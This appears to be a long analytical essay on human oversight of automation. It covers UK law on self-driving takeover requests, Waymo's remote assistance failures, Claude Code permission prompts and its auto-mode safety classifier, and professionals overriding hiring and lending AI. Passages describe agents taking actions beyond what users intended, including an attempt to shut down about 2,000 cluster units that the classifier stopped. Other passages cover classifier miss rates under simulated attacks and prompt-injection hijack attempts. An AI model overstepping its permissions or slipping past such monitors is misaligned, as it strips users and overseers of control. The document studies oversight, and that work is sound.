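Pipkorn found that full attention to the road can take up to 15 seconds to return, so a person who takes over in time may still drive badly. Stopping the film and checking the driver's gaze should help. The Law Commissions also wanted to ban users from sleeping or using hand-held devices. The Act gives users no legal reason to rush, since they keep their immunity until they take control or the time runs out. After that they are ordinary drivers, and a court may have to decide how much to expect of a careful driver who was reading ten seconds earlier.

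The most serious objection is that a stationary car on a motorway is itself a hazard. The UN regulation addresses this mainly by basing its requirements on the system's top speed. A system limited to 60 km/h may stop in its lane, where the surrounding traffic is probably slow too. A faster system must be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre to reach a hard shoulder, but it still stops in its lane if there is no shoulder or the way isn't clear.

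The Law Commissions accepted that this "may not be completely safe", and gave that risk as a reason to make users liable if they did not respond to a request. Ignoring the request would not itself be an offence. If the car parked safely and legally, the user would have done nothing wrong, but if it stopped in a motorway lane, the user could be guilty of stopping there unnecessarily or even of dangerous driving. A user's liability for ignoring a request could therefore depend on whether the road had a hard shoulder.

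That seems acceptable for someone who chose to ignore a loud, vibrating alarm, but much less acceptable for someone who has had a stroke. The Law Commissions recommended a specific defence for sudden illness in Scotland and left the question for England and Wales to a wider review of the law. The Act's chapter on the user's immunity contains no such defence.

### Liability for a job the person can do

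Both sets of rules require designers to plan for the person's failure. The UN regulation specifies what the car must do if the driver faints, leaves the seat or ignores the alarm, and sets time limits for most of these steps. The EU AI Act's duty of human oversight is much less specific. Uber had no adequate fallback for an operator who was not watching the road.

The British law then limits the person's liability to the tasks they still have. A user-in-charge must stay awake and fit to drive, notice an alarm designed to be hard to miss, and take over within a set time. Most people can do that, but few can watch a nearly perfect machine for hours without a lapse. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the request gives the user epistemic access and the waiting time gives them causal power, so it is fairer to blame them if they do nothing.

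A car that must ask before handing back control has to be much better, because it must recognise every situation it cannot handle. That is far more realistic on a motorway with no pedestrians or oncoming traffic than on a city street. If the car fails to recognise such a situation, it will not issue a request, and the user has no duty to step in. The British rules then hold the company accountable instead of the user, but there may be nobody to prevent the crash.

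## Waymo's remote staff, who answer questions instead of watching

A driverless taxi has nobody in the driving seat to respond to a takeover request. Waymo, the Alphabet company that leads the American robotaxi business, has its cars send questions to remote staff instead. The staff give advice, but the car still does the driving. Waymo classes its system as Level 4, so the car has to stay safe even if nobody replies.

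### How a car asks for help

Ryan McNamara, who runs Waymo's operations, told Senator Ed Markey in a February 2026 letter that the company's remote staff answer requests from cars and do not watch any car or group of cars. A car sends a request when it meets an ambiguous situation. The request goes to someone who is free and certified for that kind of question, such as whether the cabin is clean or which way to go around an obstacle. That person replies, usually within seconds, and is then free to take another request. The car can reject the advice. In a video Waymo published, a car delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it.

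The person answering needs some view of the scene. Zoox's reply to Markey describes a tool that lets its robotaxi staff see and hear what the car's system detects, and shows them the car's planned next move.

Many of the questions turn out to be unnecessary. A Waymo car may send one even when it could confidently proceed, and McNamara wrote that the car resolves the vast majority of its requests before anyone answers.

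In remote driving, by contrast, a person steers and brakes the car over a network. Tesla told Senator Edward J. Markey that its remote staff can drive a robotaxi at up to 10 mph (16 km/h), according to his office's report *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Waymo says it has never used remote driving. Its nearest equivalent is a tool that prompts a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph, and staff have used it only in training. Delay matters much more in remote driving than in remote advice, because the driver is reacting to an old picture of the road. The report cites research suggesting that a lag of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but Markey's office found no research or federal standard on how much lag is tolerable in remote advice.

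Waymo's remote staff don't have to stare at an uneventful road, which is the worst part of a Level 2 driver's job. Each question gives them a reason to look and something specific to look for. However, they haven't seen the previous few minutes, much like Bainbridge's operator in a sudden takeover. If the question is the right one, keeping it narrow reduces how much they need to know.

### Seventy people for three thousand cars

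Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that, as of 17 February 2026, about 70 remote staff were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 cars per person. That would be far too few people to watch the cars, but it may be plenty to answer occasional questions. Whether it is enough depends on how often the cars send questions, which all seven companies that Markey wrote to refused to disclose. Waymo called the figure a trade secret.

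About half of Waymo's remote staff work in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest work in the Philippines. The typical one-way network delay is 150 milliseconds for the American centres and 250 for the Philippine ones. Markey objected that the greater distance makes lags and disruptions more likely, that foreign centres may fall outside American data-protection rules, and that the overseas staff need only a local driving licence. Buddy Carter, a Republican in the House of Representatives, shared the concern about remote staff, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

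Waymo replied that it trains the overseas staff in local road rules and leaves collisions and dealings with the police to a team based entirely in the United States. Waymo has the stronger argument on delay. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 3.5 metres in 250 milliseconds, and it still brakes on its own. A person takes much longer than that to pick up the question, look and answer. Waymo described the average total only as "a matter of seconds" and gave no worst case, although Markey had asked for one.

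### The wrong answer in Austin

On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up children in Austin, Texas, with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, which is illegal in Texas. Nobody was hurt. Five human drivers also passed the same bus. This preliminary account comes from the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

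The NTSB has not yet established why the worker made the mistake. The worker was in the United States, so distance to the Philippines does not explain it, and a foreign licence probably doesn't either. Waymo assesses its staff on how quickly and how correctly they handle requests. Assessing speed could encourage hasty answers, but there is no evidence that this worker was hurrying.

Markey's office argued that the incident casts doubt on the companies' assurance that their cars ignore dangerous advice. It does, because of the kind of question the car had asked. A car can check a suggested route against its own sensors, as it did with the cyclist. When it asks about something it could not work out itself, it has much less to check the answer against. In Austin, the car had correctly stopped on its own, and the human's answer made matters worse.

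Texas officials had already reported at least 19 illegal passes of school buses by Waymo cars since the start of the school year, and Waymo had recalled its software in December, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). In this incident the car asked the remote staff, but a car that wrongly concludes, without any doubt, that a bus is parked will drive past without sending a question. The remote staff cannot correct it because they aren't watching.

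So the design depends on the software detecting its own uncertainty. The software in Uber's Tempe test car kept changing its classification of Elaine Herzberg, but those changes did not trigger it to slow the car or alert anyone. Asking a remote office would have been little use anyway, because the answer could easily have arrived after the crash. In traffic, a car has to respond safely to uncertainty before it contacts remote staff.

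### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog. Some cars stood at intersections waiting for an answer.

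The fullest accounts are two filings with California's Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services. Waymo (2026) submitted one, and the city's transport agency submitted the other on behalf of the police, fire and emergency departments (SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026)). Together they give this timeline:

| Time | Event | Account |
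|---|---|---|
| Noon | Cars begin to detect dark traffic lights | Waymo |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic | SFMTA |
| About 5 pm | Confirmation requests rise far above normal and answers slow down | Waymo |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out, and a stopped Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes | SFMTA |
| 5:43 pm | A dispatcher calls Waymo about a car blocking a fire crew, and is still on hold ten minutes later | SFMTA |
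| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service | Waymo |
| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives the most reports of problem cars | SFMTA |

Waymo counted 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 pm, and 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Many cars must have stopped more than once, but some news reports mistook the stops for separate cars and said 1,500 had stalled. Waymo points out that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and that over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. It has declined to say how long the cars obstructed traffic, which would be a better measure of the harm.

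The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, a Waymo car blocked public transport. The city thinks the true number of incidents was much higher, because its staff had more urgent work than filing reports. It also admits that it cannot fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut. Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency crews had to move a car, while the city documented at least four.

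A pool of helpers can fail when many cars need help at once. As a rough calculation, suppose all 829 cars had each sent one question at the same moment to 70 people, who each took 10 seconds to answer. Each person would have had about 12 questions, and the last car would have waited about two minutes. This is simplified, because the cars did not all ask at once and the same staff were serving other cities. But a car that got its answer could meet another dark traffic light at the next junction and rejoin the queue. Stopped cars also caused congestion that held up other cars. Bryant Walker Smith, in a commentary for Stanford CIS, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, and that freeing them could require moving particular cars first. That is difficult if the company treats each car's question separately.

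On a normal day, the cars' questions are mostly unrelated, so a small pool of staff can serve a large fleet. During the power cut, hundreds of cars sent the same question. The emergency hotline also jammed. Dispatchers made 31 calls to it, one of which lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. He is partly right, because Waymo could have suspended the service sooner, but it had also designed the cars to wait at an intersection until a person replied. Aurora's driverless trucks, by contrast, are meant to make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if a request goes unanswered, according to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). A taxi at a city junction has fewer places to go, but it could at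 least stop asking questions that it can usually answer itself.

Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives its cars more context and reduces the number of requests they send to remote staff. A sudden rise in questions about dead traffic signals also triggers an internal alert, so managers can react earlier. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's representatives said they had improved staffing for major incidents but would not give numbers (KQED, *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, 2026). The county's transport authority reports that Waymo gave its hotline staff more training and now sorts problems by priority (SFCTA, 2026). A California law gave companies like Waymo until July 2026 to start connecting emergency crews to a person within 30 seconds.

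These changes should help in the next power cut. Letting the cars cross dark junctions with fewer human checks seems a reasonable trade, given how many they crossed that day. But in an earthquake the mobile network might fail too, and then the cars could not reach the staff. The city has asked regulators to make companies plan for such emergencies and rehearse them with local agencies.

### AI agents that stop to ask

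Some AI agents also pause to ask their user a question, for example when an instruction is unclear. A permission prompt is different, because the product's settings can require one even when nothing is unclear. In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of how people use agents, based on traffic from developers who build on its models and from its own coding agent, Claude Code. Claude Code paused for clarification more often than people interrupted it, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*.

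We can't infer much from that about whether it asked at the right moments. An agent could ask often, as Waymo's cars did about thousands of ordinary situations, and still miss the one misunderstanding that mattered. To test this, researchers would have to count how often the agent had asked beforehand in the tasks that went wrong.

The study also found that experienced users let the agent run with fewer approvals but interrupted it more often. Digital Watch takes this as a sign that users get better at judging when to step in. A simpler explanation may be that someone who approves every action can object at that point and has less need to interrupt. Either way, these users have a way to catch mistakes that the agent doesn't detect, which Waymo's remote staff lack. They can catch these mistakes only while they are watching, and the longest sessions in the study ran for more than 40 minutes.

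A programmer answering a coding agent's questions has some advantages over Waymo's staff. The questions are often about what the programmer wants, which the programmer knows best, and a coding task can usually wait. Questions could still queue up on a smaller scale for someone running several agents at once, especially if one broken tool makes them all stop and ask the same thing.

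## Approving a coding agent's actions one prompt at a time

Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, showed a permission prompt by default and waited for an answer before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic has published detailed figures on how people respond to these prompts.

### What a permission prompt shows

A command is a line of text that tells the computer to do something, such as install a package or delete a folder. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Let the Agent Do It?* that before approving a command, the user has to judge what it would do and whether it fits the task they gave the agent.

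Most prompts give the user little help with either judgement. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares the approval designs in use and finds that most prompts show a raw command on a single line. In some products, the user sees only a request to allow the action. Written plans and previews of file edits give the user much more information, but most requests are for individual commands, which come with neither.

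Even a user who reads every word of a prompt may not learn what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. The prompt does not show that code, so the user would have to find and read the file. Of the 290 reports the paper examines, 31 involved an uninformative prompt, and 80 involved users who had turned on automatic approval. Those users accepted the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session.

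In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the user has causal power, because refusing a command stops it, but often lacks epistemic access.

### How often users say yes

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave 93%. Anthropic takes such figures as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people stop reading prompts closely because they have answered so many.

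The approval rate alone cannot show this, because most commands are safe. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous. A perfect reviewer who refused only dangerous commands would approve 99.9% of them. Real users refuse about 30 in 1,000, so they would be refusing at least 29 for some other reason, such as that the command wastes time. The approval rate would be the same whether or not the dangerous command was among the 30.

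Anthropic contrasts the 97% approval rate with users' responses to Claude Code's plans, which they reject 39% of the time. This suggests that people read and object when they get something worth reading. But a plan also gives them more to disagree with, such as a poor choice of method, so attention doesn't explain the whole gap between 39% and 3%.

Users' settings are better evidence that many no longer want to check. By June 2026, 49.5% of people who used Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt, and this share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every command. Another 43% allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive, because a Python script can delete files or send data elsewhere. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission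 prompts switched off.

People describe their own habits more favourably. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners in mid-2026 and then surveyed others, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click every ten seconds defeated the point of using an agent to work faster.

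Most respondents (76.6%) also said they checked requests more carefully when an agent asked to write, delete or gain extra privileges. One interviewee had stopped to question an agent that asked to delete the computer's C drive. If people do read selectively, a high approval rate for routine commands would be harmless. Testing whether they do requires showing them a dangerous command and observing their response.

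### The swapped-command experiment

Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving the prompt did no damage.

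Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked the command. Anthropic gave the same commands to the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, an AI model that decides whether an action may run. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 (89%). Anthropic published the number of commands that only the classifier blocked and the number that only the person blocked, and subtraction gives the rest of the table.

| | Person blocked it | Person approved it | Total |
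|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Keeping a person as a second check, in case people and machines make different mistakes, would have added almost nothing here. If a company had blocked every command that either the person or the classifier refused, it would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone.

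People also contributed less than their overall catch rate of 13.6% would suggest. If the two checks had failed independently, people would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, but they caught six. A shortfall this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time if each tester's result was independent of the others. The results may not have been independent, though. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used, and a few especially deceptive ones could account for much of the shortfall.

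The most likely explanation is that some commands were hard for anyone to recognise as dangerous from the text alone. An organisation that estimated the risk of running both checks by multiplying their miss rates would therefore underestimate it. In this experiment, that calculation gives about 9.5% of dangerous commands getting through, but 10.4% did. The difference is small only because the person added so little protection.

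People also did worse as sessions went on. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early, but only about 5% of those after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change. The drop resembles the vigilance decrement in drivers, although these testers were busy answering prompts rather than waiting for something to happen.

The figures may exaggerate how much any one person's attention declined, because each tester faced only one dangerous command and the figures therefore compare different people. People who instantly approve everything get through more prompts in a session, so the testers who had answered 50 or more may have included more people who were hasty from the start.

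### Why people miss rare dangers

Psychologists have documented a similar problem in visual search, the task of finding a particular item in a picture. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) showed that people are much more likely to miss something they seldom encounter, which is called the prevalence effect. According to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of the targets when the target appeared in half the pictures and 30% when it appeared in 1% of them.

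Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, slipped 50 breast scans showing cancer and 50 normal ones into a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed about as rare as usual. Six radiologists later looked at all 100 scans in one session, where half showed cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in ordinary work than in the session. This is close to what Anthropic did with its swapped command, except that the radiologists were doing their real jobs.

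Researchers have proposed several causes of these misses. People who rarely find anything may stop looking sooner, or get so used to answering "no" that they press the button before they have finished looking. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of the misses to drifting attention, based on an experiment with 60 people. All three could affect a programmer who has just approved 50 harmless commands.

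At the assumed rate of one dangerous command in 1,000, checking rarely finds anything. A programmer who gets 100 prompts a day would meet a dangerous command about once every ten working days, and finding it would take about four hours of reading at 15 seconds per prompt. The real rate could be much lower or higher, depending on the agent and the task.

Visual search is still only an analogy, because the prompt shows the tester the command. The tester has to understand it and see that it is dangerous. Someone who doesn't know what a command does will miss the danger however often the command appears. The experiment had no group of testers who saw dangerous commands frequently, so it can't show how much of the failure came from those commands being rare.

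*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), an experiment by one independent researcher, allows a rough comparison. In it, 113 people outside the software industry supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 people who had to approve or block each action blocked 59.6% of those seven and approved 94.1% of the actions that the task required.

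These people did far better than Anthropic's testers, and unwanted actions were far more common. But they had only 18 prompts to answer, all in plain language, and some of the unwanted actions were fairly harmless, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which most people allowed. Together, the two results suggest that people can tell good requests from bad ones when the prompts are few and readable, though they still approved about 40% of the actions they hadn't asked for.

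### How far to trust the comparison with the classifier

Anthropic has an interest in this result because it sells Claude Code and developed the classifier. It published the experiment in the announcement that made auto mode the default, where it also reports that business users of auto mode ship about 25% more code changes. This doesn't make the figures wrong, but Anthropic doesn't explain who chose the dangerous commands or how, and commands that were easy for the classifier would inflate its 89%.

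The testers also had less reason to be careful than real users, because the code wasn't theirs and they would have lost nothing if it had been deleted. They were also working in a controlled environment, and three of the people Salerno and colleagues interviewed said they paid less attention when an agent was running in one. Programmers working on their own projects might well catch more than 13.6%.

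They would also know what they had asked for, which the classifier can misjudge. In the earlier post, Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far while trying to help. It missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

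Users can judge whether a command goes against their intentions better than any outside observer, because they know what they meant. The testers in the experiment lacked that advantage because they had no project of their own, and so had few intentions that a command could violate. Anthropic compiled the 52 cases partly from actions that its employees had refused, so people had caught at least some of them. The finding that a person adds only six catches in 1,053 may therefore not hold for actions whose danger depends on what the user wanted.

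The swapped command may also have looked out of place. If it was unrelated to the task, it should have been easier to spot, which makes the testers' performance look worse. But a tester might have mistaken a bizarre command for a fault in the study and approved it.

Anthropic does not report how often the testers or the classifier raised false alarms in the experiment. The rate matters because a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%. In the earlier post, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees. For people, the best available figure is the 3% of prompts that users refuse, which overstates their false alarms because some refusals are correct. Using these figures and the assumed danger rate of one in 1,000, the outcome for 10,000 commands would be as follows.

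| | Dangerous commands blocked, out of 10 | Safe commands blocked, out of 9,990 |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 1.4 | Up to 300 |
| Classifier | 8.9 | 40 |

So the classifier probably doesn't have a weakness that the missing false-alarm figures would reveal. At this rate of dangerous actions, about four in five of its blocks would be mistakes, but a mistaken block does little harm when the agent can try another way. The table combines results from different people, tasks and versions of the classifier, so it gives only a rough idea of the size of the difference.

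Anthropic also looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model judged that 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The sessions came from real projects, which addresses one weakness of the experiment. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have been more experienced or given the agent different work. The percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they are not rates of harm for Claude Code as a whole.

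There is strong evidence that the classifier is better than a typical user at spotting plainly dangerous commands, because these flaws can't easily explain a gap of 75 percentage points. It is much less certain that the classifier beats a careful user who knows the project, and Anthropic acknowledged that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

### Replacing the prompt with an automated check

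Anthropic responded by no longer asking people about most actions. On 14 August 2026 it began making auto mode the default for new sessions on several subscription plans, and in October it announced an extension to most Claude apps.

In auto mode, Claude Code can read files and edit those inside the project without a check, because the user can review or undo the edits later. The classifier checks riskier actions, such as shell commands. It first makes a quick judgement that errs towards blocking, then reasons more carefully about anything it flagged. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which Anthropic removed so that the agent could not use them to get an action approved. It also checks commands that would otherwise be allowed by a user's broad rules, such as a rule permitting anything run with Python.

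When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the job or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval. This is similar to conditional automation in a car, except that the agent can safely wait for an answer. But the user, who may have been doing something else for an hour, now has to approve actions one at a time from an agent that has repeatedly tried to do things it shouldn't.

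If people missed unwanted actions mainly because they are rare, filtering out safe requests should help them judge the rest. Yan's experiment had a condition much like this, in which an AI model let eight actions through automatically and sent the other ten, including all seven unwanted ones, to the user. The 44 people in this group blocked 53.9% of the unwanted actions, slightly fewer than the people who had to approve everything. The filtering saved them time but did not make them better at judging the remaining requests.

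Letting users set rules in advance worked even less well. For each of four kinds of action, such as spending money, a third group in Yan's experiment chose whether the assistant could always do it, never do it, or do it only with permission. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, and then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about. The share of unwanted actions they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than in the group asked to approve each action individually. Yet the groups did not reliably differ in how much control they felt they had, so a user's sense of control is poor evidence that approval is protecting them.

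The case for fewer prompts also has some theoretical support. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) modelled a reviewer who gets tired and found that sending them more actions to review could make the outcome less safe, because minor requests use up attention needed for dangerous ones. The paper did not test real reviewers, so the point at which more prompts become harmful is unknown.

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that a company's customers depend on. This is sensible because such reviews are rare enough to do properly, and the user knows beforehand that the stakes are high. But the user has to recognise a high-stakes task and switch modes before starting it, and an agent could turn a low-stakes task into a high-stakes one. During one long session at Anthropic, Claude tried to shut down processes on about 2,000 units of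 a computing cluster, and auto mode stopped it.

The classifier also needs somebody to check it. Apollo Research, an AI safety firm, tested it with simulated attacks, and the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic made improvements. Another firm made 720 attempts to hijack the agent with instructions hidden in material it read, and none succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in auto mode. But fewer than one attempt in a thousand succeeded even with auto mode off, so that result mostly reflects the models rather than the classifier.

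### Supporting the person who approves

Mitchell and colleagues would rather make the person better at the job. They argue that companies developing and using AI agents should design for the limits of human attention, and propose a long list of measures. They tested none of these themselves, and most of the evidence they cite comes from other kinds of work.

#### Planted errors

An employer could insert known errors into an agent's output and check whether the overseer catches them. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an overseer who misses one could be given a break, a different task or more training. Anthropic's experiment shows that inserting errors is technically easy, since it only required changing the text of a prompt.

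Airports already do something similar by projecting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested the principle on 102 students who searched for a letter that appeared in 10% of displays. Adding extra displays that contained the letter, and telling the students afterwards where it was, helped them find more of the real targets, while false alarms remained rare.

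However, the benefit depended on the planted targets closely resembling the real ones. Dangerous commands take many forms, so a programmer who keeps seeing fake deletions may get better at noticing deletions but still approve a command that leaks a password. Results from other studies are mixed. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases was no better at finding cancers than having two people read each scan. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe's group tried. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and these also raised false alarms.

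Planted errors may be more useful for measuring attention than for improving it. A company that relies on approvals could use them to learn whether its staff catch 14% of dangerous commands or 60%. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the results to judge employees' performance.

#### Breaks and rotation

Mitchell and colleagues cite a 2015 study of rest and vigilance by Helton and Russell in support of breaks. They cite 1996 work by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy on monitoring automated systems in support of rotating people between tasks. For sharing long jobs among several people, they point to the US rules that limit airline crews' working hours. These precedents are reasonable, but none involves permission prompts.

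Anthropic's figures suggest that rest could help only to a limited extent. Even if fatigue caused the whole decline over a session and a break reversed it completely, the testers would have blocked only about 17% of the dangerous commands throughout.

#### Batch review

Under batch review, the agent finishes a logical unit of work before the user examines all the changes together. The user has fewer decisions to make and more context than a single command provides. Mitchell and colleagues offer little direct support for batch review, only a website about coding practices and a working paper. The 39% rejection rate for plans offers some indirect support, since a plan also presents related steps together.

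Batch review suits edits that the user can easily reverse, but it comes too late for a command that deletes a database. Approving a plan beforehand avoids this problem only if the agent keeps to the plan. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as an accurate account of what it would do.

#### Deliberate friction

Mitchell and colleagues also want some approvals to take more effort. For instance, before users approve a consequential action, the system might ask them to record their own view or state what assumption their approval rests on. They cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, which found that forcing people to think in this way can reduce over-reliance on AI advice. It also suggested that people may like such systems less.

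Making users wait before approving a command is unlikely to be enough. Becker and colleagues note that a compulsory delay before answering did not eliminate the prevalence effect in visual search. The user has to do something that requires understanding the command.

Nobody will do that a hundred times a day, and users who find prompts tiresome can already turn them off. Friction is therefore practical only for a small number of actions, which an automated classifier could pick out. The question to the user could then be whether they really agreed to this particular action, since that is what the classifier most often gets wrong. A plain yes-or-no prompt would not be enough at that point, because Yan's participants approved nearly half of the unwanted actions that a filter had picked out for them.

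## Checking AI advice without time pressure in hiring, lending and medicine

A recruiter comparing two applicants or a doctor reading a scan has much more time than a driver supervising a car, who may have only seconds to notice a hazard and act. If time pressure caused most of the failures on Volvo's test track and on the road, recruiters and doctors should be good at catching an AI system's mistakes.

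### An experiment with 1,411 recruiters and bankers

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, tested whether professionals correct an AI system that discriminates. In the test, 1,411 human-resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany chose whom to hire or lend to (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*).

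The applicants were real people, but the job and the loan were artificial. Earlier, 528 members of the public had added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. They had also received a loan of 100 points, which became 300, and decided how much to repay. A good hire had completed many sums, and a good borrower had repaid a lot. The professionals earned more if they chose well, but the average payment was only about €4 to €6.

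Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants, with each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. About a third of the professionals chose without help. The others also saw grades from one of two AI systems, including a grade for each characteristic the system used. One system used all six characteristics and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The other, "fair" system ignored gender and nationality. The researchers told these professionals which system they had, and warned those with the discriminatory one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

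These were good conditions for oversight. The overseers worked in the relevant professions, knew about the flaw, and could see how much gender and nationality had affected each grade. They also said they cared more about being correct than being fast.

Even so, the advice did not improve their choices. The table shows how the applicants they chose had performed, compared with the applicants with the better AI grades.

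| | Lending: average points repaid | Hiring: average sums completed |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals without AI | 109.1 | 59.1 |
| Professionals with the discriminatory AI | 109.8 | 59.9 |
| Professionals with the fair AI | 107.2 | 59.9 |
| The discriminatory AI's own choices | 119.8 | 64.8 |
| The fair AI's own choices | 114.9 | 61.2 |

Without AI, the professionals did no better than chance. With it, they still did worse than if they had followed its grades. Even when the system rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for random picks.

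The AI systems' advantage in the table might shrink with new applicants, because the researchers trained the systems on the same 528 people and did not test them on a separate group. The fair hiring system's choices were barely better than the average applicant, who completed about 61 sums, so a recruiter lost little by ignoring it. The lending results are stronger evidence that the professionals rejected useful advice.

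### What guided the overrides

The professionals followed the fair system and the discriminatory one equally often. If they had been overruling the AI to protect applicants from discrimination, they should have followed the fair one more often. Afterwards, they also rated both as equally fair, although the researchers had told them which one they were using.

Before making any choices, the professionals had stated which kinds of applicant they preferred. On average, both Germans and Italians preferred applicants of their own nationality. These preferences predicted their later choices about as strongly with AI advice as without it. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, the conference paper on the experiment, concludes that people overrode the fair system partly to favour applicants who matched their own preferences.

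Because the preferences were equally strong, a less sinister explanation is that many of the professionals may have glanced at the grades and then decided much as they would have alone, with the same prejudices. But the result for the applicants is the same. For instance, the fair system did not remove German professionals' bias against Italians, even though it ignored nationality.

The discriminatory system also influenced the professionals, even though they often ignored it. With its advice, they were less likely to choose Italians. The effect on women is less clear. Without AI, the professionals had somewhat favoured women. According to the summary of the 2025 report, the discriminatory system introduced a bias against women. In the detailed results, however, the system mainly offset the existing preference for women overall, and it produced a bias against them among male professionals.

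Gaudeul and colleagues describe the problem as algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. This is nearly the opposite of automation bias, the error that the EU AI Act tells overseers to watch for. Claude Code users, by contrast, approve nearly all permission prompts. Effort may explain part of the difference. A programmer gets work done by approving a command and has more to do after refusing one. Choosing either applicant took a single click, so agreeing with the AI saved no effort.

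Interviews with 13 of the professionals suggest that their employers' views also influenced them. They distinguished their own biases from their employer's, and generally put the employer's view first without much wish to challenge it. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and complained that they never learned whether a decision had turned out well. Without that feedback, recruiters cannot tell whether their overrides help. The professionals' impressions of their own behaviour were also unreliable, since those who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely to have followed it than the others.

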